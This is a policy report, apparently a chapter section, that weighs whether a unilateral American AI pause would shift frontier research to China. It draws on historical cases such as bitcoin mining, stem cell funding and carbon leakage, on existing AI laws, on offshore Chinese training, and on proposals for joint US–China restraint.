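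Between the end of April and the end of August, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. These figures overstate how much mining moved, because a country's share also rises when miners elsewhere switch off. If American miners had added no capacity while world capacity fell by 38 per cent, their share would still have reached 27 per cent.

Absolute figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) give a better idea of the ban's effect. Miners measure capacity in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses at a numerical puzzle) per second. American capacity grew from 15.7 to 26.2 exahashes between January and June 2021, about 11 per cent a month. It then grew by about 15 per cent a month, reaching 71.0 in January 2022, when the earlier rate would have brought it to only about 53. So perhaps 18 of the 45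 exahashes that the United States added after June came from the ban. This estimate is crude, since it assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. But world capacity had almost fully recovered by December 2021, so displacement was probably high.

Bitcoin's design explains the speed, because the software releases new coins at a nearly constant rate however many machines compete for them. When 38 per cent of the machines stop, each remaining machine earns about 1.6 times as many coins, so anyone who could plug in a machine abroad had an immediate reason to do it.

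Some of the machines never left China. China's reported share of world capacity fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29 per cent in September. Miners could hardly have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many had kept mining and disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries. Part of the apparent move abroad that summer was therefore probably mining that had stayed in China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share at 12.2 per cent five years after the ban, still the third largest in the world.

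The ban rid China of most of its bitcoin mining, as the government wanted, but the Cambridge researchers cite work suggesting that it made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. People who worry that AI research will move to less careful laboratories fear a similar outcome.

### American limits on stem cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves) that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. States, companies and private donors could still pay for new lines. The limits lasted until March 2009.

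Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that American scientists also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. They counted the later papers that cited the founding work in each field. American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level they expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and by 2007 they could no longer detect one. Research at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, helped by private money such as the roughly $50 million that donors had given Harvard's stem cell institute by 2006. Research elsewhere in the country recovered only partly.

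An American shortfall counts as displacement only if foreign scientists did more research as a result. In their main comparison, Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in foreign stem cell research relative to research on RNA interference. Much of the missing American work may have gone undone for a few years, though their result doesn't rule out a modest increase abroad.

Others doubt that there was a lasting shortfall. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells and found that the American share was 34 per cent, the same as for RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no decline in the relative American contribution. The answer depends partly on which papers one counts, since American performance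 looks worse among papers that cite the founding work than among papers that create or use the cells.

However, Vakili and colleagues' comparison includes countries with strict laws on embryo research, which weakens it. These countries, including Germany and Japan, wrote 25 per cent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic stem cells. Their restraint should have raised every other country's share, but the American share did not rise. Compared only with permissive countries, the United States had a share of 39 per cent for embryonic stem cells, 48 per cent for RNA interference and 40 per cent for other stem cell research. Under the funding limits, the American share was therefore either almost as large as expected or about a fifth smaller, depending on whether the benchmark is other stem cell research or RNA interference. The strict laws clearly reduced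 a country's share more, because they closed off private and state money too.

The best evidence of displacement comes from research on deriving new cell lines, which the policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that the American share of this research fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 13.89 per cent in 2002–2005, while the British and Chinese shares each rose by 16.67 percentage points. These percentages seem to rest on very few papers, since they fit 5 American contributions out of 36 in the later period and perhaps 2 out of 8 in the earlier one. American scientists may have published more of this work than before, and lost share because foreign scientists increased theirs much faster.

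Vakili and colleagues quote interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil called embryonic stem cell research a strategic field to enter because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. Opponents of restraint expect Chinese laboratories to respond in the same way. American scientists also responded by working with foreigners. Almost 30 per cent of their papers on embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad, usually in a permissive country. Both countries learned from this work, which is missed when it is counted as either American or foreign.

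The United States lost a few years of growth in the field but remained the leading country, with more than four times as many papers as Britain, the runner-up.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. According to Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, the country gave up weapons that spread two lethal diseases (anthrax and tularemia), three meant to incapacitate people and two meant to destroy crops. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

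The Soviet Union's Central Committee instead approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including at least seven plants that could together start producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. Soviet leaders kept denying that the programme existed even after a defector gave Western governments a detailed account of it in October 1989. Opponents of one-sided restraint find this the most worrying precedent because the rival continued in secret while promising to stop.

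It is much less clear that the Soviet Union expanded its programme because the United States had stopped. Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928, when no other country had a programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the later expansion to the government's view of foreign threats, how it chose new weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted to work on genetic engineering decided to "play the military card" to get support. None of these motives required an American withdrawal. But the relevant Soviet documents are still classified, so this explanation relies mainly on accounts from scientists who were not present when leaders made the decision.

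American intelligence may have made matters worse. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviet Union that the United States had a secret offensive programme, until officials in Washington stopped the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest in their history that this false belief may have led to a larger Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, after interviews with Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both views could be right if the deception influenced the choice of one weapon but not the whole programme. Either way, if Soviet leaders were reacting to the United States, they were reacting to weapons they thought it still had. Similarly, an AI pause would do little to calm a race if China did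 not believe the pause was real.

Soviet scientists also depended on earlier American work. Leitenberg writes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. The American decision could not undo the spread of that knowledge. A government that pauses AI research would have the same problem with everything its laboratories have already published.

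The United States lost little by restraining itself. It gave up the ability to retaliate in kind but still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet weapons could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. The danger fell mainly on Europe and China, and it was hidden from America's allies.

### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963, six months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner. The government paid most of the development costs of the aircraft, the Boeing 2707, and its supporters warned that cancelling it would hand the market to the Europeans and the Soviet Union. On 24 March 1971, after the programme had cost about $1 billion, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end its funding. *Clipped Wings* (1982), Mel Horwitch's history of the dispute, describes how campaigners against sonic booms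 allied with critics of the expense.

The supporters were right that foreigners would carry on. Concorde entered service in January 1976, and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. But the American withdrawal doesn't seem to have led anyone to build more. Britain and France had committed to Concorde more than eight years before the vote, and they built far fewer aircraft than they had planned. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options on Concorde in January 1973, and only Air France and British Airways ever operated it, with 14 aircraft between them.

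Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, used a lot of fuel, and governments didn't want sonic booms over their cities. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which made the aircraft less useful to every airline. A country with a large market can therefore reduce work on a technology abroad as well as at home. The United States lost several thousand jobs and the money it had already spent on its own supersonic airliner, but Boeing went on selling slower airliners to the world.

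AI companies already have paying customers, and Concorde never had many, so the warning about handing over a market is more plausible for AI. But the people who predicted that foreigners would persist also assumed they would profit, and Concorde's makers persisted for decades without doing so.

### Heritable gene editing

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. Since December 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with such an embryo. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to try to protect them from HIV.

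He Jiankui's project went ahead in China after the United States had forbidden such work, but nobody has shown that the American rule affected it. He Jiankui had returned from America to a post in Shenzhen in 2012, before Congress acted. Chinese guidelines also already prohibited the work, though without criminal penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has explicitly covered implanting edited embryos.

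Other countries didn't rush to take China's place. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it. Privately funded companies may still test those rules. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up, had looked at working in places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

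China's response contradicts the idea that its government will always exploit what others forbid. But the government gave up very little by stopping embryo editing, which has few medical uses because parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by choosing among unedited embryos. Embryo editing also offers no obvious military or economic advantage, so stopping it was far easier than stopping frontier AI would be.

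### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied displacement most thoroughly in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. They usually forecast the rate of leakage by running a model of the world economy with and without a climate policy, such as a carbon tax in the rich countries, and comparing emissions. Most leakage in these models happens in two ways. Steel and cement makers that pay the tax lose sales to foreign competitors that don't. Countries that burn less coal and oil also push down their world prices, which encourages other countries to burn more.

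Most forecasts put the rate of carbon leakage between 5 and 20 per cent. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared twelve models and found rates of 5 to 19 per cent, with an average of 12. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) let energy-intensive industries relocate more freely and got rates as high as 130 per cent, at which the policy would increase the world's emissions. *Spill or Leak?* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2014) found that the rate can turn negative if cleaner technology spreads from countries with the policy to those without it.

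Studies done after climate policies took effect have generally found less carbon leakage than was forecast. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence in trade data that the European Union's emissions trading system had moved emissions abroad. One exception is *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), which estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8 per cent.

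The forecasts and the measurements differ partly because they concern different policies. Modellers often assume that firms pay the full price for every tonne. In Europe, a permit cost less than €10 a tonne for most of the period from 2012 to 2017, and heavy industries got many of their permits free because governments feared leakage, so factory owners had little reason to move. Studies of trade also can't detect leakage through world fuel prices, which accounts for much of the leakage in the models, and most cover less time than it takes to move a steelworks. The measurements are therefore good evidence that a mild policy with exemptions causes little displacement, but poor evidence about a much stricter policy, such as a complete pause on frontier training.

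The fuel-price effect has a close parallel in AI. If American laboratories stopped training, they might buy fewer chips, and the price would fall for laboratories elsewhere. Export controls would keep many of the cheaper chips out of China, and American companies might keep demand up by using their idle chips to serve customers. Without either of these effects, a pause could make Chinese research cheaper even if no researcher or investor moved.

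### What makes work move

The table compares the cases. Its estimates of displacement are judgements, except for carbon.

| Restraint | Displacement | What the restraining country lost | What helped or hindered displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, China, 2021 | High, within months | Most of an unwanted industry | Portable machines and immediate profit |
| Stem cell funding, United States, 2001 | Low overall, perhaps higher for new cell lines | A few years of growth | Skilled laboratories abroad, but other money at home |
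| Biological weapons, United States, 1969 | Unknown; the Soviet expansion probably had other causes | A means of retaliation | Easy to hide, but no commercial profit |
| Supersonic airliner, United States, 1971 | None visible | About $1 billion already spent, and jobs | High costs and few buyers |
| Heritable gene editing, United States, 2015, and China, 2019 | None established | Very little | Cheap and easy to hide, but little demand and wide disapproval |
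| Carbon emissions, mainly Europe | Forecasts mostly 5 to 20 per cent; measurements often near zero | Some sales in heavy industry | Goods that cross borders easily, but factories that don't |

Displacement was fastest where people could move the equipment. A bitcoin miner needs little more than a machine and cheap electricity, whereas frontier training needs many thousands of chips, fast connections between them, and a building with an enormous power supply. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, often to convert the sites they already have. They are reusing their power and land because good sites are hard to find. An American laboratory that wanted to leave would also struggle to find a site, though it could instead rent chips in a foreign data centre.

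Governments can also choose whether to let equipment leave. Chinese companies made most of the world's bitcoin mining machines, and the government let them keep selling abroad after it banned mining at home. Stopping those sales could have slowed the industry's recovery. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A pause with strict controls would prevent the export of equipment, which mattered most in bitcoin's recovery, but a pause with generous chip sales would not.

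Foreign competitors stand to make more money from AI than from most of these technologies, since no foreign company could make much from germ weapons or edited embryos. The profit would come more slowly than in bitcoin mining, where a miner's income rises as soon as others switch off. If American laboratories paused, they would keep most of their customers until a foreign laboratory produced a better model. Chinese laboratories would then have a good chance of taking business from them. Investors would expect this and might pay for the research in advance.

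If only the United States paused, Chinese laboratories would have no rule to evade and so nothing to hide. Some American companies, however, might continue in secret, as the Chinese miners did. This would be harder for them, because miners can scatter their machines among small sites, while a frontier training run still needs a great deal of equipment working together. The Soviet programme would be the more relevant warning if both countries had promised to pause.

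Other countries also move faster if they don't need the leading country's research. Bitcoin mining requires no foreign research, and by 2001 laboratories in Israel, Australia, Britain and Singapore already knew how to work with embryonic stem cells. Chinese AI laboratories are skilled too, but during an American pause they would have less and less to copy. AI is as commercially attractive as bitcoin mining, but it is harder to move abroad, and the countries behind the leader depend more on the leader's research.

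The work is also less certain to go to China. Bitcoin miners went to countries with available electricity and tolerant governments, and American stem cell scientists found partners in Canada, Britain and Israel as well as China. American AI researchers who wanted to continue might prefer Britain, Canada or the Gulf states, where they could still buy American chips. Their move would make a pause considerably less effective as a safety measure, because the research would continue. But it would not give China the lead, so it supports a different objection from the one opponents of restraint usually make.

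These six comparisons deserve only modest weight, partly because this report includes them because they are well known or somebody measured them. Governments also tend to give up things they don't value highly. Many senators thought the airliner a bad investment, and Chinese officials regarded bitcoin mining as a waste of electricity. The losses in these cases may therefore have been small mainly because governments chose technologies they valued little, rather than because restraint generally does little harm. None of the cases combines AI's commercial value with its dependence on scarce chips. High profits would draw foreign laboratories to take up the work that a pause stopped, while a shortage of chips would limit how much of it they could do.

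## Whether rules on AI have moved research to other countries

Governments have also passed rules on AI itself, which provide some direct evidence in addition to the cases of bitcoin mining and stem cells. A rule has moved research if a laboratory, researcher, investment or training run went to another country because of it. An executive's threat to leave counts only if someone then leaves. A delayed product launch doesn't count, because the company still develops the product in the same place.

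### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. OpenAI did its research in the United States, so the ban could not have moved any of it out of Italy, but it does show how people respond when a government blocks an AI tool.

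Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, but "output" here means only the chance that a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program, on the code-sharing site GitHub. On an average day, only 2.4 per cent of programmers with an employer or other affiliation did so, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output didn't change significantly, programmers without an affiliation showed no effect, and releases soon recovered.

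Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which compared over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer wasted time on ChatGPT's mistakes. They judged experience by the age of a programmer's GitHub account, a crude measure.

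Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban, whereas the earlier study covered only four days. Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent, or about a day and a quarter of work per programmer over four weeks. It fell most among novices, the opposite of the earlier result. The longer period makes this study the better guide to a lasting ban, but it counted new projects and code changes, which are a poor measure of the value of the work.

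Programmers in Italy could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's own coding assistant, and many also got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent that week. A laboratory can't use a VPN to train a frontier model, but it can rent chips abroad.

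### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. Developers must document their models and, for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks. The duties apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Boston would still have to comply if it wanted European customers, so it would gain little by moving.

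Companies have reacted to the EU's AI Act mainly with warnings and late launches. In May 2023, when the Act was still a draft, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In 2024 Apple held back new AI features from European iPhones, and Meta withheld a model that could handle images. But Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta's complaint was mostly about data protection, so neither delay is good evidence about the AI Act.

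An effect on investment would be harder to see, because the money might never arrive. European AI companies already raised far less than American ones before the Act, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the Act reduced investment. A fair test would compare European AI start-ups with other European software start-ups, before and after the Act. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began, so the Act didn't deter every investor. But Mistral and its main investor, the Dutch company ASML, had joined dozens of European companies that summer in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the law.

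In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies can evidently get a law softened without leaving. If they expected this, they had less reason to move, and the fact that they stayed is weak evidence of how they would react to strict rules that they thought would last.

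### California and New York

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, these laws require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules they set for their models, and forbid them from punishing whistleblowers. The companies must also test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, for example by hacking critical infrastructure, and tell the government if it could.

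Companies have so far only had to prepare for New York's law. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence that the law is harmless, since a year is a short time to move a large laboratory. Construction in other states isn't good evidence that the law is driving companies out. Oracle has been building a huge data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, but the work began before California passed its law. In any case, a company's move from California to Texas wouldn't help China.

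The stronger reason to expect few departures is that the rules are cheap. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost as follows:

1. Two non-profit organisations that test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI would pay its staff more, so suppose that it spends $25 million on similar tests.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. The tests would add at most a thousandth.
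3. People who work in AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, extra staff and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
4. The next set of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent.
5. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2 per cent increase in training costs leaves it with an effective advantage of 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

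Alexander also considers a tenfold compute advantage to be worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute buys the same amount of time, a rule that raises costs by a fraction *c* shortens the lead by

$$\text{time lost} = \text{lead} \times \log_{10}(1 + c)$$

The table extends the estimate to heavier rules.

| Increase in training cost | Compute advantage left | Part of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|
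| 1% | 9.9 | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% | 5 | 4 to 7 months |
| 900% | 1 | All of it |

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The 1 per cent figure is a guess from private conversations. The tenfold advantage is between countries, while Parrack's ratio for the leading laboratories is only about three and a half. A fixed cost of $25 million would be a far greater burden for a company that spent $100 million on training, though New York's law exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

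The most serious weakness in Alexander's estimate is that it treats delay as an expense. A rule that delayed a model by a month would use up an eighth to a quarter of the four-to-eight-month lead that testers measure, however little money it cost. But even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, existing laws would not come close to giving China the lead.

The obvious reply is that activists start with small demands and move on to larger ones. Alexander accepts that future rules might slow American AI substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. He says the fear of China would then be a relevant objection. Larger demands have come sooner than that, in Amodei's November proposal, whose waiting periods and power to block training belong much further down the table than 2 per cent.

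Alexander also argues that light safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. California requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which might make Chinese espionage harder. Chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to detect. And if modest rules prevented a small disaster, they might prevent the harsh laws that would follow it. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and reporting security measures does little to prevent espionage if the measures are poor.

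### Rules on the users of AI

Rules for people who use AI may do more economic damage than rules for the few companies that build frontier models. Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It requires institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as schools, hospitals and employers, to assess every year whether their systems discriminate. The institutions must also notify the people affected and let them appeal.

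OpenAI can easily afford a compliance department, but a small clinic might decide that AI isn't worth the trouble, and a start-up might never find its first customers. Alexander thinks that rules of this kind threaten the American position more than safety rules do, because China hopes to win on applications.

This argument is based on the design of the law and includes no count of the clinics that gave up. Programmers who lost ChatGPT completely under Italy's ban produced perhaps 6 per cent less. Paperwork should do less harm than a ban, so that figure is a rough upper limit, though only for one profession and one early tool. The loss would be larger with better tools. Still, slower adoption is a different loss from the one that opponents of restraint usually describe, because a hospital in Denver can't move to Shenzhen and its paperwork doesn't stop laboratories from training models.

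### Chinese companies that train abroad

The best-documented case of AI research moving abroad after a restriction involves Chinese companies. American export controls made it hard for them to buy the best chips for use in China, so they rented those chips in Southeast Asia.

In 2025, according to Asia Times, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, November 2025) described this as common practice. Chinese companies usually leased data centres that foreigners owned and ran, and an operator in Singapore called that country "an obvious choice". The Carnegie Endowment concluded in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seemed to have trained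 their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The arrangement was legal because the controls covered chip shipments, not remote use. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip exports to most countries, partly to keep frontier training in the United States and among trusted partners. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

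ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 1.03 million Nvidia H100 chips in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than a third of the compute the article attributes to China, and more than its figure for either Chinese-made or smuggled chips. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a single project, with the operator Aolani Cloud, that would add the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s. Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the project was still a plan.

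Chinese companies seem able to use foreign chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another, and the engineers in Kuala Lumpur avoided the distance problem by carrying the data on a plane. The reporting on Alibaba and ByteDance also contradicts ChinaTalk's view.

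The million chips cannot all be counted as displaced research, because companies also use foreign data centres to run finished models, and ByteDance would want some near its foreign users even without the controls. Nobody has published how much training the controls prevented in China or how much of the foreign training replaced it, so the displacement rate is unknown. However, companies did move important training runs abroad within a few years of losing access to the best chips at home.

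The American government responded in stages. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, said that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by a foreign company. BIS (2026) also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had.

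A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.
- Data centres that work together as one count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites.
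- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

The US rule on China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres has gaps. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, and ByteDance runs one of the largest. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that operators must identify their users, but a Chinese company might conceal its identity by renting through a local firm. The rule will have stopped some displacement if Chinese companies lose their leases and their next models arrive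 late, but it will only have moved the work again if they rent from countries that enforce it badly.

### Why a pause would be different

A company will usually obey a rule if obeying costs less than leaving. Obeying a safety law that adds 1 or 2 per cent to training costs is much cheaper than moving thousands of staff and finding a new electricity supply, and a company that leaves may still have to follow the law to keep its customers. Few laboratories are therefore likely to move under such laws, even if all of them would leave under a harsher one, so these laws are a poor test of whether strict rules would move research. Anthropic's six-week training delay is also a poor test, because the company chose it and could end it at any time.

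A pause would stop the research. Even the milder plan to limit capability research to 5 per cent of a company's compute would, on Gan's assumptions, cut that research by nine tenths. If Chinese laboratories carried on as before, this cut would eliminate a tenfold American advantage, whereas the existing laws reduce it to about 9.8 times.

The Chinese companies are a better guide to what American ones might do under a pause, because the controls deprived them of something essential. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad, using data centres in Malaysia that brought the country rent, but they kept their models and didn't hand their work to a rival. American laboratories could do the same, which would defeat the purpose of a pause while letting them keep their lead.

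A government could try to prevent this by applying a pause to companies instead of places. The November rule already works this way for China, since it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not where the chips are. A similar pause would bind an American company in Malaysia as much as in Texas. To escape it, the company would have to become foreign, and the US government could then block chip sales to it.

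## Whether both countries could restrain research together

A pause that bound American companies wherever they operated would leave Chinese laboratories free to carry on. An agreement that bound both countries would overcome this objection, as long as each government could tell in time whether the other was cheating.

Supporters of an agreement often accept that research would continue in China if it were restrained only elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect an American pause to gain only about six months before a Chinese company catches up. They also think that developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped, so they want the two countries to bring nearly all others into the agreement.

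### Plan A and Plan S

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its authors call a recommendation and not a prediction. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and start again in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

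1. The two governments order the few companies that design and make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.
2. They trace the chips that already exist, mostly through sales records. The group expects to find 98.5 per cent of them.
3. Owners move their chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can watch what the other is doing.
4. Companies train new models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
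5. At the level of top human experts, progress stops for some years while these models work on alignment.

Developers would also have to publish their research. Chinese laboratories would benefit from it, but that would matter less under a deal, because they would have to stay under the same ceiling.

The economy still grows rapidly in the Plan A scenario, with yearly growth reaching three-digit percentages. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the lead author, mentions that only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI is that powerful, a slower path still brings enormous gains, and if it isn't, the deal sacrifices less growth but is also less necessary.

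The group also offers a stricter alternative, Plan S, which is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could still use R1. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

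Plan S also bans some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The ban would cover between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. It might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

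Alexander thinks China might agree to restrain research because it is losing the race, and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be giving up a lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, so an American government would sign only if it feared a race more than it valued winning one.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a government would have to fear losing control of superintelligence before a moratorium served its own interests. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none.

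Racing improves a country's chance of beating a paused rival, but it helps less if nobody is sure what superintelligence requires. The model measures this uncertainty with *σ*. If *q* is a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it will keep to a joint pause when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

and it will pause even against a racing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma}-1\right)q - 1$$

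For two equal countries, *q* is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | *C* at which a joint pause is stable | *C* at which each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously would presumably put *C* well above 1.6, since winning is worth only 1 on the same scale.

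Countries can do worse when one is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with *C* at 2 and the other values as in the first row. The leader then pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. Opponents of restraint fear this outcome, but in the model the leader still wins 62 per cent of the time after pausing.

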